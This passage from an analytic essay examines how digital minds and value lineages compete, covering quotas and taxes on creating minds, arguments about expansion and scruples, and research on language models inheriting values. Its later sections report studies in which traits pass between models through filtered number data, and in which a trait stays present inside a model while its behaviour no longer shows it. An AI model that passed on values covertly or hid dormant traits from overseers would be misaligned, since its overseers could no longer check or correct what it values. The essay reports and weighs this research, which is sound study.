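The proposals affect different shares. A hypothetical town of 100 people has $1 million in total. The ten richest people have $91,000 each, and the other ninety have $1,000 each. A digital mind costs $100 to create, and everyone spends a tenth of their wealth on creating minds. Each sponsor's lineage owns the hardware its minds run on, so creating minds doesn't change the lineages' shares of wealth. The table shows the first round under each rule.

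| Rule | New minds | Richest ten's share of new minds | Richest ten's share of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1,000 | 91% | 91% |
| $900 bond for each mind | 90 | 100% | 91% |
| One permit per person, not for sale | 100 | 10% | 91% |
| One permit per person, sold for $500 | 100 | 100% | 86.5% |
| 10% capital tax, paid out equally in cash | 1,000 | 83% | 83% |
| 10% capital tax, spent on equal creation grants | 1,900 | 48% | 83% |

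If each new mind has a vote, political power gradually comes to match the third column. If sponsors must instead share their votes with the minds they create, the richest ten keep 10 percent of the votes under every rule.

A bond limits destitution by ensuring that each mind starts with something to live on, but it does not reduce the advantage of wealth. The richest ten residents create nine minds each, while an ordinary resident would have to put in everything she owned to create one. If the other ninety residents pool their budgets, they can afford nine minds, but the richest ten still create 91 percent of the new minds. The bond therefore favors lineages with savings, or with good credit if the law lets them borrow the bond.

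In his reply to Shulman, Hanson describes a private alternative to a legal bond. Before a copy is made, the emulation agrees to the resources the copy will start with and to the copy's life ending when it can no longer pay to live. This allows copies with few resources as well as copies with secure funding. Bostrom and Shulman doubt that consent is enough protection, because an unusually compliant mind could agree to bad terms and then copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. A legal bond rules out such agreements, but it also prevents the creation of some minds who would have been glad to live on less.

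Under an equal quota, each person gets one permit and cannot sell it, so headcount follows the number of people instead of their wealth. The ninety ordinary residents gain, and votes stay in the same proportions. But the richest ten keep their money and can spend it on faster hardware for the few minds they have. A mind that runs ten times as fast can do the work of ten with only one permit.

The effect of a quota also depends on whether new minds receive permits of their own. If every mind gets one each round, a lineage that uses all its permits doubles every time. After ten rounds, it is 1,024 times as large as a lineage that started at the same size and used none. Such a quota reduces the advantage of wealth but favors those most eager to multiply. To avoid that, the law could give permits only to the original residents. Each lineage could then add the same number of minds each round,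 regardless of its size.

Under a **tradable quota**, residents may sell their permits, so buyers can create more minds and sellers gain some wealth. If the ninety sell at $500 a permit, they collect $45,000 in total and create no minds. The permits go to whoever gains most from another mind, who may not be the richest person. The buyer could be a sponsor whose minds earn high wages, or one who wants minds that share her values badly enough to accept a loss. If minds can vote, a resident who sells her permit also sells political power, unless sponsors have to share their votes.

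**Capital tax.** A flat tax doesn't change anyone's share of wealth by itself, but how the government spends the money can. In the table, the town collects $100,000 and pays every original resident $1,000. The ninety now have 17 percent of the wealth instead of 9, and they create 17 percent of the new minds.

**Creation grants.** The same $100,000 could instead buy each resident ten new minds. The shares of wealth are the same as with the cash payments, but the ninety now create 52 percent of the new minds, because people must spend all of a grant on creating minds and spend only a tenth of their cash that way. A government that wants to change headcount should therefore prefer grants, while one that cares about wealth could use either.

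This assumes that residents choose what their minds value. If the government chooses, it becomes a sponsor, and its lineage makes up 53 percent of the new minds. Grants only for eudaemonic designs would be a version of Bostrom's subsidy and raise the value share of eudaemonic minds without favouring any private lineage. But they would also favour sponsors who are good at convincing officials that a design is eudaemonic.

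### Taxing copies instead of banning them

In his original paper, Hanson advised that politicians under pressure to restrict emulations should tax them and their copies instead of banning them, and give the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose out. He expected emulations to raise total wealth, so a transfer could in principle leave everyone better off, whereas a ban would eliminate the gains. In the debate, he noted that such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich if one counts each copy separately.

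Hanson also thinks strict limits would be hard to enforce. Suppose a mind's hardware costs $1 a year and the law sets a minimum wage of $100 a year. An emulation called John Smith needs 10,000 workers for a new business. Hiring them legally costs $1 million a year, while running 10,000 hidden copies of himself costs $10,000, plus the cost of hiding the computers. His copies won't complain to the authorities. To catch him, inspectors would have to examine every computer that could run emulations efficiently, or know how many workers each product requires. Governments would also have to prevent "free wage zones" abroad, which Hanson and Hughes agree would take global governance. Hanson finds it hard to imagine regulation raising wages to more than ten times their unregulated level.

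A tax of $99 per copy would tempt John Smith to evade it just as much, but a government can set a tax low. At $2 per copy, hiding 10,000 copies would save him only $20,000 a year, which might not cover the cost of hiding them. The tax would still triple the cost of running a copy, so wages would settle higher and there would be fewer copies.

Selection would continue under the tax, but it would favour somewhat different minds. Minds that earned a lot per copy would pay the tax easily, while copies that earned barely more than their hardware costs would disappear. The science fiction writer David Brin, commenting on the debate, thinks that taxing rapid reproduction would encourage sponsors to invest more in fewer offspring, even if it made the poorest emulations poorer. A tax on each copy would also encourage sponsors to run one mind at double speed instead of two at normal speed, since this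 would halve the tax and use about the same hardware. There would then be fewer minds, but each lineage would pay for about as much thinking as before. A tax on hardware would avoid this distortion, but it would no longer discourage sponsors from dividing their hardware among many slow minds.

Inspection might also become easier than Hanson expects. Hughes argues that cheaper surveillance would make laws affordable to enforce and leave voters to decide how much privacy to give up. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could search a private computer, report any crime and then erase its memory of everything else. They also warn that cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

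### Who writes the rules

All these rules give lawmakers influence over which values spread. Hughes openly accepts this, saying that if competition rewards tireless workers who never organise, society can create conditions that reward other traits. But someone has to choose those traits, and people who mistrust markets may have no more reason to trust a government, because lawmakers could call their own values worthwhile and tax people who hold others.

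Copying would make this more dangerous. According to Shulman, a government could fill its police, army and civil service with copies of one loyal emulation, and reset them to a saved state before their opinions changed. There might be one such official for each of the other residents. He says the same system could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Bostrom also concedes that creating a singleton could increase the risk of a permanent, oppressive global regime.

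Shulman and Bostrom discuss the related worry about designing minds to support the existing order. We might object if parents genetically engineered their children to be obedient. But parents can leave a child's dispositions to chance, whereas a programmer may have no neutral default, since any training method gives a mind some preferences rather than others. This is a fair defence of choosing a mind's preferences, but it doesn't settle who should choose them or whether they should favour the people already in power.

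The lineages that benefit from a law can help keep it. Suppose a government gives grants for creating minds that support the ruling party, and each of those minds can vote. After a few rounds, they could elect the legislators who decide the next grants. Vote sharing would prevent this by leaving power with the original citizens and their successors, however many minds anyone created. But it would also preserve the first electorate's majority, and a mind that disagreed with its sponsor could rarely vote the rules down.

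## Does caring about anything besides growth slow growth?

Position one assumes that wanting leisure, art or long lives slows a lineage's growth, and position two that it needn't. Such aims might slow growth because the lineage spends on them while it is still growing, because it has scruples that rule out profitable methods, or because its aims require a kind of mind that gets less work done. Waiting to spend avoids the first problem but not the other two.

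### Expand first, spend later

Shulman argued for waiting in a 2012 blog post, *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start colonising an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they can also expand at close to top speed until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then start creating happy lives.

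Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, argued that if nothing travels faster than light, selection may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave, including how long they stay in one place and how many new "seeds" they launch from it. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an essay that generalises this idea, quotes his prediction that colonists far from the starting point would mainly value "whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge". Shulman replied to Hanson that they needn't value this for its own sake.

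He estimates how much carrying a further purpose would slow a self-replicating probe. The probe already needs engines, a factory, an AI system, star charts and technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to create happy lives at the end might add one part in a billion to that data. The probe could even carry a single instruction to obey later messages. Since the rest of the probe would weigh far more than its memory, Shulman suggests the extra load might slow it by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light years behind, a distance light covers in about four days. Meteorite impacts and uneven gaps between stars would matter much more.

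These figures are guesses, because nobody has designed such a probe. But even a slowdown a million times larger would leave a gap of only 10,000 light years over a distance of ten billion. However, Shulman's argument depends on the race ending at some point, because in an endless universe the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones.

The Locusts also have the advantage of not minding waste. Locusts left behind the frontier might dismantle whole solar systems to build rockets with a one in ten trillion chance of catching up. Shulman accepts that the Eudaimonians would burn resources too early on, when a little extra speed wins a lot of territory. As the universe fills up, extra speed wins less, so they would cut back well before the end. The Locusts would carry on, but by then they would gain hardly anything.

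One commenter on the post agreed that this could work, but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control to compete as hard as everyone else and wait until a place was far behind the frontier before using it. Another reply pointed out that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

Spending before launch poses a larger difficulty. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) derives limits on very fast settlement from the energy and matter it needs, and concludes that when two groups of the same species race for the universe under transparency, the group with more resources completely preempts the other. If so, a group that had spent slightly more on itself at home might lose everything, even if its probes had to carry very little. The Eudaimonians would have to start putting off spending on themselves long before launch, while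 they still had lives of their own to enjoy.

They might also have an advantage at that stage. A commenter defending Shulman's argument argued that the first launches would take huge resources, and that few people would support machines that only multiply. Probes that promised to create something people cared about would be easier to fund.

### The price of spending along the way

The growth-ratio formula shows how much a lineage loses if it doesn't wait. Suppose two lineages start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything, and its wealth grows by a factor of 10^13, or ten trillion. The other diverts 1 percent of its growth to art, leisure or happy children, so its growth ratio is 0.99. It ends with 10^(13 × −0.01) = 10^−0.13, or about 0.74, times as much wealth as the first, which is 43 percent of their combined wealth.

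| Growth diverted to other aims | Final share of wealth, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 3.7% | 25% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 25% | 0.06% |

Over this much growth, a lineage can therefore grow a little more slowly without falling far behind, but not much more slowly. If people give up a tenth of their growth to make life pleasant, they end up with a twentieth of the wealth they would otherwise have had.

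Over the whole period, the lineage that diverts 10 percent spends about 56 billion times its starting wealth. If it had waited, it would have ended up richer by about 9.5 trillion times its starting wealth. If a happy life always costs the same, it gave up about 170 happy lives at the end for each one it paid for along the way. Someone who cares equally about happy lives in any century would therefore wait, but someone who wants to enjoy her own life, or to help people who are alive now, has a good reason to spend sooner.

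Hanson's warning on Overcoming Bias applies to people in the second group. He says that those who put effort into things other than reproduction, such as altruistic efforts to help civilisation now, must accept that tendencies like theirs will become a declining fraction of future behaviour. Someone who saves to be altruistic later hasn't yet given up any growth, so the warning doesn't obviously apply to her.

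*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* calls the case for waiting the "convergent preemptive colonization argument" and considers it a better reason to expect weak selection than the possibility that advanced civilisations might all converge on the same moral truth. But it notes that the argument suits some values better than others. A civilisation that hates to be the direct cause of "space pollution" can't expand first and act on that value later, because expanding causes the pollution.

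### Scruples about methods

In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith examines the strategy-stealing assumption, a term he takes from Christiano. This is roughly the assumption that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage because they can copy any strategy their rivals use.

Carlsmith thinks this could fail in several ways, many of which involve scruples. Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal. The most competitive strategy might require suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which they would count as a loss in itself, though a rival might not. They may have to protect frail biological humans, whom an enemy could threaten. They might also stop to ask whether a plan is wrong, while a less reflective rival goes ahead and gains from what, on reflection, it would consider a mistake. Good agents can't remove any of these disadvantages by putting off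 their spending, because they can delay building a concert hall but can't later undo having exploited people.

Some people take comfort from the fact that liberal societies seem to have done well without giving up their scruples. Carlsmith replies that this evidence covers about a hundred years and a small part of the range of possible political strategies. Others hope that cooperation is useful enough for kindness to survive. Carlsmith allows that this may be partly right, but points out that the usefulness of cooperation gives the powerful little reason to be kind to the weak.

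How much a moral scruple slows growth depends partly on whether there is another way to get the same result. A commenter on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* imagines a case where civilisations must run computer processes that suffer to reach full technological maturity. If there is no other way, civilisations that refuse will fall under the control of those that go ahead. But if there are many routes to maturity, a civilisation that refuses may lose little.

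How often the scruple applies also matters. Suppose a lineage refuses to join in a theft that doubles its rival's wealth at the start. If the two were equally wealthy before the theft and grow at the same rate afterwards, the honest lineage keeps a third of their combined wealth however long growth continues. Over a growth factor of 10^13, it would lose just as much from a scruple that lowered its growth rate by 2.3 percent throughout. A modest rule about how to treat workers could therefore reduce a lineage's wealth more than refusing to commit one enormous crime. The exception is a race like Sandberg's, in which a single early advantage may decide the outcome.

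Carlsmith worries most about agents with locust-like values, which might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Two agents who both wanted to use galaxies for something, even paperclips, could agree not to do this, since the waste leaves both worse off. No such agreement is possible with the locusts, because they like burning galaxies. Carlsmith is therefore optimistic that coordination can prevent waste that nobody wants, but he doesn't think it solves the problem of a rival that wants the waste.

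The difference between him and Shulman is largely about physics. Burning a galaxy would give the locusts a large advantage if it made them 1 percent faster, but if the gain were only a trillionth, they would have destroyed their own territory for almost nothing. Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on space colonisation and leaves the question open. A commenter on the talk thinks there is about an 80 percent chance that defence is easier than attack in space, so that whoever reaches resources first can hold them with little effort. On that view, doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 percent of the future's value in expectation. The same commenter admits that the most efficient structures in space may be easy to hit because they can't dodge quickly enough.

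Carlsmith concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways. He thinks the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against locust-like values, even though the power to impose it could lead to tyranny or stagnation. His conclusion is weaker than position one. When questioned after the talk, he conceded that his method is "a little cheat-sy" because he can choose the rival. It would be surprising if no possible set of values had an advantage over ours, but perhaps nobody will ever hold one that does. A ruthless empire could also have taboos that put it at a disadvantage.

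Yet locust-like values may spread even if no agent starts out as a full locust. Carlsmith suggests that agents who come to want power or growth for its own sake may gain an advantage, which would create a gradient towards those values. There is no such gradient if wanting power or growth only as a means works just as well. So his worry depends on some reason why having a further aim makes it harder to gain power or grow, such as that the aim brings scruples or makes the agent's mind work less well.

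### Minds that get less done

Bostrom's scenarios about the loss of fun and consciousness concern the design of minds. If a mind that can enjoy music does accounting more slowly than one that can't, it won't catch up by postponing concerts for a million years, and would have to lose its ability to enjoy music instead.

Shulman's superorganisms, whose members sacrifice themselves for the group, are one of the clearest examples of how caring about something besides growth can slow growth. An emulation who wants to go on living can't match them by postponing that goal, because their advantage comes from being willing to die right away.

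Whether this threatens her values depends on what they are. If she wants distant galaxies to be full of people who live long lives, she can pay a superorganism to supply the labour for that aim, as in Carlsmith's example of the security guard. If she wants the workers themselves to live long lives, she has to accept the lower output. If she thinks it is wrong to create workers who die every evening, the problem is again one of scruples.

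Competition may also preserve some good things because competence requires them. Locusts would still have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so Carlsmith expects them to be highly intelligent. He leaves open whether every mind that can model and reflect on itself is conscious. If so, a mind couldn't give up consciousness to become more productive without also losing abilities it needs. He is more doubtful that pleasure would survive in the same way.

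A mind that plans to spend its wealth in a billion years has to keep the same goal until then. In the comments on *Why might the future be good?*, a reader objected to Christiano that such minds might be too inefficient to survive. The reader noted that many AI researchers seemed to prefer "heuristic soup" designs, which follow a jumble of rules of thumb instead of pursuing a fixed goal, but allowed that a goal-stable mind might still survive as a singleton. Christiano had already answered that rivals without foresight would be weak in the long run.

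That is a good answer for rivals that can't plan, but it is less convincing for a rival that plans well and doesn't care whether its goals change. Carlsmith's list includes this case because such a rival saves whatever others spend on preventing value drift. Suppose preventing drift reduces a stable lineage's growth by 1 percent. By the earlier calculation, the lineage ends with 43 percent of the wealth and its rival with 57 percent. But by then the rival's wealth may serve a hundred different sets of values, none of them the original ones, so the stable lineage's values could still have the largest value share. The objection is strongest if preventing drift greatly slows growth, or if the slower lineage can't keep its wealth.

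### What would tell the views apart

We can't tell what lineages want just by watching them grow, because an altruist who is waiting behaves much like a locust. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) similarly argues that people with very different moral views agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any goal. That agreement is likely to break down once people have all the useful things they need and turn to what they want for its own sake.

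A better test would compare lineages that have different final aims but reinvest the same fraction of their income. If the case for waiting is right, they should grow at about the same rate. If the lineages that want only growth still grow faster, the cause must be something other than spending, and the obvious candidates would be scruples or the design of the minds. Researchers could separate these two with emulations by taking two copies of one person, removing a single trait such as the love of music from one copy, and comparing their output under the same rules. This would also test Hanson's claim that breaks and friendships help people work.

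Small effects on growth would be hard to detect. At 5 percent growth a year, a lineage that loses a tenth of its growth to other aims would fall from 50 percent of total wealth to 38 percent in a century, which observers might notice. One that loses a hundredth would fall to 49 percent, and ordinary luck could easily hide that.

There is little evidence so far. One commenter on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* thinks selection within our civilisation is fairly weak, since the people trying to control advanced AI seem more power-seeking than average but not drastically so. The author replied that the race for space, where selection might be stronger, hasn't begun.

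Engineering might settle part of the question before then. If good propulsion lets even half-hearted colonists travel at close to the speed of light, as another commenter suggests, enthusiasm for expansion makes little difference to how far they get. Tests of weapons and defences would matter too. Assadi lists a strong defensive advantage as one of three conditions that could in principle stop competitive pressure, along with a world government and strong multilateral coordination. If the first settlers could hold a star system with a small fraction of its resources, a lineage with scruples might claim less territory than its rivals, but it could keep what it claimed and use it as it liked.

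## Do new minds keep the values their sponsors intended?

A lineage can keep all its wealth while most of that wealth stops serving its original values. Suppose two lineages start out equal and both grow ten-trillion-fold, or about 43 doublings. Each still has half of their combined wealth at the end. But during each doubling, 5 percent of the first lineage's wealth that serves its original values passes to minds that have changed their aims, and none of it comes back. By the end, only 11 percent of the lineage's wealth serves those values, which is less than 6 percent of the combined total. A lineage that kept its values perfectly but diverted a tenth of its growth to art and leisure would have done about as badly. If the loss per doubling were 0.1 percent, 96 percent of the first lineage's wealth would still serve its original values.

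Sponsors therefore have as much reason to worry about whether new minds hold the intended values as about growth. How closely a mind's values can match those intentions depends on whether the sponsor copies an existing mind or designs a new one, and on what happens to the mind afterwards.

### Copying a mind and changing it later

Values are easy to preserve when an emulation is copied, since its makers can check each copy against the original. For self-replicating machines, Bostrom suggests encrypting the control system, so that a random change would almost certainly destroy the machine instead of giving it new aims. Emulations also don't age, and backups in several places would protect them from accidents. The first holders of a set of values could therefore, in principle, live indefinitely and never need successors to carry on those values.

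Checking a mind when it is copied can't reveal how the copy will change over the next year. Identical copies sent to different jobs will soon differ. Bostrom thinks a mind could become ruthless as it matures, even if nobody could have found a trace of ruthlessness at the start, and that ideas picked up from others might bring it out.

He suggests a "safety pact" as a safeguard. Before changing itself, a mind gives agents it trusts the power to undo the change if they believe its earlier self would not have approved of the result. For example, one of the rainforest foundation's emulations who wants to install a negotiation module could first leave an unmodified copy of herself in charge for a month. If the copy interviews her and finds that she now sees forests mainly as bargaining chips, it restores the earlier version.

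Bostrom offers this only as an idea worth exploring, and it has gaps. If the emulation makes a fresh overseer before each upgrade, each overseer starts with the values she has by then, so a long series of small changes could pass every check. She could instead keep one overseer from the beginning, but after a hundred upgrades it might not understand her well enough to judge. A pact also protects the values she had before the change, which may not be the ones her sponsor wanted.

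Shulman would rely more on testing. All copies of a saved emulation start with the same loyalties, so a sponsor can put some of them through psychological tests and staged situations, and observe their software directly. The results apply to every other copy when it starts, so the sponsor learns more than any employer can about a human recruit. Deleting copies early, as his superorganisms do, would deal with later changes in loyalty.

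A trick that subverts one digital mind will probably work on its identical copies, so a lineage that had kept its values for centuries could lose them within hours. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an attacker could hack or replace a whole population of digital minds and leave the hardware intact. The attacker would then take over that population's production, whereas killing a country's human population destroys its economy.

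### What exact copying does to selection

Fidelity also limits how far selection can go. In 2007, Yudkowsky, in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, objected to the common view that evolution will continue wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. He was talking about evolution strong enough to build complex new features, and he gave a list of conditions for it:

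- There are entities that replicate.
- They vary substantially in their characteristics.
- They vary substantially in how much they reproduce.
- The characteristics and the reproduction stay correlated.
- Descendants inherit the characteristics with high fidelity over a long range.
- Newly created individuals often make up a significant fraction of the breeding population.
- All this remains true through many rounds.

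Corporations compete and sometimes spin off new companies, but they don't reliably pass on their character, because much of it comes from their leading officers, who can't be duplicated. If a company's spin-offs hardly resemble it after four generations, the effects of selection can accumulate for no more than about that long. Copying DNA, by contrast, introduces about one error per hundred million bases per generation. A gene with a 3 percent advantage can spread over 768 generations, and other genes that depend on it can then arise.

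Machines that copy themselves exactly lack the variation that natural selection needs. The selection term in Price's equation is a covariance, which shrinks as individuals become more alike, even if the correlation between a trait and reproduction stays perfect. Yudkowsky imagines a tiny machine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and a version with a lucky fault that takes 999.99999 seconds and so grows about 1.00000001 times as fast. By the time the ordinary machines had multiplied ten-trillion-fold, the ratio of faulty to ordinary machines would have risen by only about 0.00003 percent. The machines would run out of matter after a small number of generations, and from then on selection would need frequent deaths to make room for new copies.

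A reader replied under the post that selection can have important results without building anything complex. If a machine that copies itself lost the circuit that makes it stop, a single step of selection would be enough for its descendants to overrun everything. The reader argued that, in the same way, a type that was very rare among Hanson's space colonists at the start could eventually dominate the frontier.

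Both points seem right, and together they suggest that if copying were nearly perfect, selection would favor some of the initial variants until no variation was left. If a set of values has a 10 percent advantage in each round, its share rises by 2.4 percentage points per round when half of all minds hold it, but by only 0.09 points when 99 percent do. Its share stops rising once every mind holds it.

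Yudkowsky measures selection in bits, each of which halves the number of candidates. Picking one person from the eight billion alive today takes about 33 bits, whereas he speaks of hundreds of bits for the complex features of a corporation. Selection among exact copies could therefore find the living person most eager to be copied, but the stranger minds in Bostrom's scenarios would require new variants. Engineers can introduce very large changes, as Yudkowsky says human designers already do in corporations.

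Exact copying helps a sponsor if its values spread about as fast as its rivals' values. The sponsor's share then stays roughly the same, and copying errors don't create new kinds of rivals. If its values spread more slowly, exact copying won't stop its share from shrinking, because the faster lineages also copy themselves exactly.

### Children and new employees

Human families pass on values far less reliably. Children often share their parents' religion and politics, but friends, schools and public events shape them too. Suppose children keep, on average, half of the difference between their parents' politics and everyone else's. After four generations, or about a century, only a sixteenth of the original difference would remain. The one-half figure is only an illustration, and the real one probably varies with the belief and the community.

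Leakage like this can cancel a large advantage in births. Bostrom cites research in which Roman Catholic women had about 20 percent higher reproductive fitness than women of other religions. By the earlier leakage formula, that advantage disappears if one in six children of Catholics leaves the Church and nobody joins. Education is a clearer case. In the same research, university-educated women had 35 percent lower fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. If degrees passed only from parent to child, graduates would be dying out. But their share of the population has risen in most countries, because universities also enroll the children of non-graduates.

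Christiano, who called children "lossy copies" in *Why might the future be good?*, also argues that selection can act only on traits that one generation reliably passes to the next. Genes can carry a desire for sex or food, but they can't easily carry a plan for the year 3000, so human evolution has had little chance to favour people with such plans. Direct control over the next generation's values would remove that limit.

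A hypothetical example illustrates his point about foundations. A foundation starts with a fully committed staff and replaces a tenth of them each year. It hires from a population in which one person in five shares its aims, and it can't tell which. After ten years, about 48 percent of the staff are committed. If it could replace everyone who left with a copy of a founding member, all of the staff would be committed at the moment of copying. Better interviews would raise the percentage at a human foundation, but not to 100.

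### What language models take from their makers

A mind designed from scratch has no original to compare it with, so its makers have to train their values into it. Current language models offer some evidence on whether a maker's outlook ends up in the product. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models on 3,991 politically relevant people, using whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported.

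The researchers first asked each model to tell them about a person, such as Edward Snowden, without asking for its opinion, because a model's answers to direct questions can change with the wording. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description and asked how the writer probably felt about the person, on a scale from very negative to very positive. They also labelled each person with political tags to see which causes a model tended to favour.

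The models differed by region largely as expected. Western models gave relatively positive ratings to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. The German model Teuken, whose makers wanted it to reflect European values, was an outlier in French and Spanish. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured people with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok gave higher ratings to those who stood for national sovereignty and centralised authority.

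This shows that a model's origin is related to its outlook, but not that makers can install the values they want. Buyl and colleagues didn't try to identify causes, because most developers reveal too little about how they build their models. The available training text, the people who rate answers, local law and deliberate policy could all produce the same pattern. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were also closer to xAI's than to Google's, which would be odd if each model simply reflected its owners' politics. The same model also gave different assessments in different languages, though a sponsor who wanted a mind with one settled set of values would presumably want those values to hold in every language.

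Liu, Xu and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026). They used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They trained three small models on mixtures of these answers, varying the first group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. On the questions covered in training, models trained on a modest majority for one side gave that side's answers even more often than the mixture did. This effect was much smaller when the models reasoned before answering. On questions outside the training, the models' answers also moved towards the majority side, but less.

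A maker can thus push a model's answers in a chosen direction fairly easily. If makers trained new minds on a mixture of everyone's opinions, the exaggeration would also bias transmission towards values that are already common.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train new models on text that older models wrote, and a new model can inherit traits from the older one that the text doesn't seem to contain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments in which Cloud and colleagues found this effect, called subliminal learning. For instance, Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes showed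 the teacher's preference for cats.

Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. They used 10,000 number sequences per training set and tested student models with 50 questions, each asked 100 times. In one case, a model that normally mentioned wolves in 9 percent of its answers did so in 50 percent after training. When the researchers removed the standard instructions that had preceded every training example, the figure dropped to 13 percent. The effect also vanished when they trained the whole model instead of using LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small add-on.

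Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning can survive full training, at least in a very small model. They also tested pairs of models with less and less in common, and found that closely related models passed on traits much more strongly. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97 percent of students favoured the target animal more than any student in a control group did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19 percent did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

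It isn't clear how much of this involves inheriting values. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier tests used teachers that liked the thing in question, so they can't distinguish a student that has acquired the liking from one for which the thing is merely more salient. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student can pick up a different trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

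Liu and colleagues' results bear more directly on values. They took "teacher" models trained to favour one group's opinions and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests of common sense, general knowledge and mathematics. Smaller "student" models trained on those answers shifted towards the teacher's side on an opinion survey. This happened with every test and every student, whether the groups were divided by party, education or religion. Two of the three students came from different model families from the teacher.

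This would let a lineage's values spread without the lineage spending anything. Suppose the rainforest foundation saves money by training its new minds on accounts that the contract lawyer's copies have prepared. The new minds might lean slightly towards the lawyer's values, and checking the accounts for opinions wouldn't reveal the problem. The lawyer's value share would rise, while her shares of wealth and headcount stayed the same.

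### Whether trained values last

Liu and colleagues also tried to undo what they had taught. They made eleven versions of one model, ranging from siding with Republicans on every question to siding with Democrats on nearly all of them, and then trained each version again on a new mixture of training data. When the second round used imitation of sample answers, a roughly balanced mixture brought all eleven back to the middle. When it used pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the versions stayed close to where they had started unless the new mixture leaned clearly the other way. With some sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture could bring certain versions back to the middle.

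The order of training also mattered. Some models had gone through three stages of training and ended on the side where they began. When researchers then trained them on the opposing group's answers, about a quarter of their answers flipped. In models that had switched sides along the way, 62 to 83 percent flipped. A sponsor who buys a finished mind and retrains it may therefore get the right answers at first, but a mind that is easier to change later. Sponsors who control training from the start have an advantage that a simple test of opinions wouldn't show.

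Those experiments followed one model through a few stages of its development. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a trait through ten generations of models. They taught a model to prefer owls and had it produce 30,000 number sequences. They removed any sequences that contained words and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. Each copy then produced the sequences used to train the next. When asked to choose an animal, the first model mentioned owls in all its answers. The figure fell to 56 percent in the next generation and 21 percent in the tenth, averaged over three chains. The original model, without this training, never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

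After the first step, the trait lost about a tenth of its strength per generation. If a value's share shrank at that rate, the lineage would have to grow about 11 percent more per generation than its rivals to stay level. This is a poor estimate of what a sponsor would face, because nobody was trying to pass on the love of owls after the first generation, and a sponsor who cared about owls would copy the model or teach each generation directly. On the other hand, Vo and colleagues chose two of their three chains because the first model produced many usable sequences. In a further chain, where the first model answered mostly in words, the trait died out.

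They also found that a model can have a trait without showing it. When they removed the model's standard instructions, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity was still shifted toward that of the owl-loving models. An overseer who watched only a mind's behavior could conclude that an unwanted value was gone when it was dormant.

None of these studies measures the kind of inheritance on which the argument about digital populations depends. In the ten-generation chains, each model was a fresh copy of the same original, so changes couldn't build up as they would if each generation started from the last. The researchers decided how to train every successor, whereas digital minds might decide this for themselves. A chain's values also had no effect on how fast it grew. And the models gave up nothing by naming an owl or answering a survey question, whereas a lineage's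 values matter when it has to give something up for them. A better test would run for hundreds of rounds, with models that have different aims earning resources and using them to train successors. Researchers could then see what the last generation did when pursuing its aim meant giving up resources.

### Owners, customers and regulators

Even a maker with perfect control over a mind's values must still choose whose values to give it. Owning the hardware doesn't settle that choice, as the pension fund example showed. A company that designs minds has more influence than a passive shareholder, but it has to design minds that customers will buy.

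Buyl and colleagues noticed a possible effect of the market in China. Baidu's model was more favourable to people associated with central planning, and more supportive of China and Russia relative to the United States and Europe. Alibaba's leaned the other way on both. They suggest that Baidu was aiming at Chinese users, while Alibaba wanted to beat Western models on international rankings. Both are large companies under the same government, so regulation alone doesn't easily explain the difference. But the market explanation is a guess based on two products, and the companies' owners or engineers might have had different preferences.

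A developer that insists on giving minds its own values may grow much more slowly. Suppose a mind costs $100 to make, and customers pay $130 for one that shares their values but only $115 for one that shares the developer's. Two developers start with equal wealth and reinvest everything. By the time the developer that adopts its customers' values has grown a hundredfold, the one that insists on its own has grown less than twelvefold and owns about a tenth of their combined wealth. Yet all the minds it made share its values, while there may be no minds that share the richer developer's. Most of the minds share the values of the customers, who own neither company.

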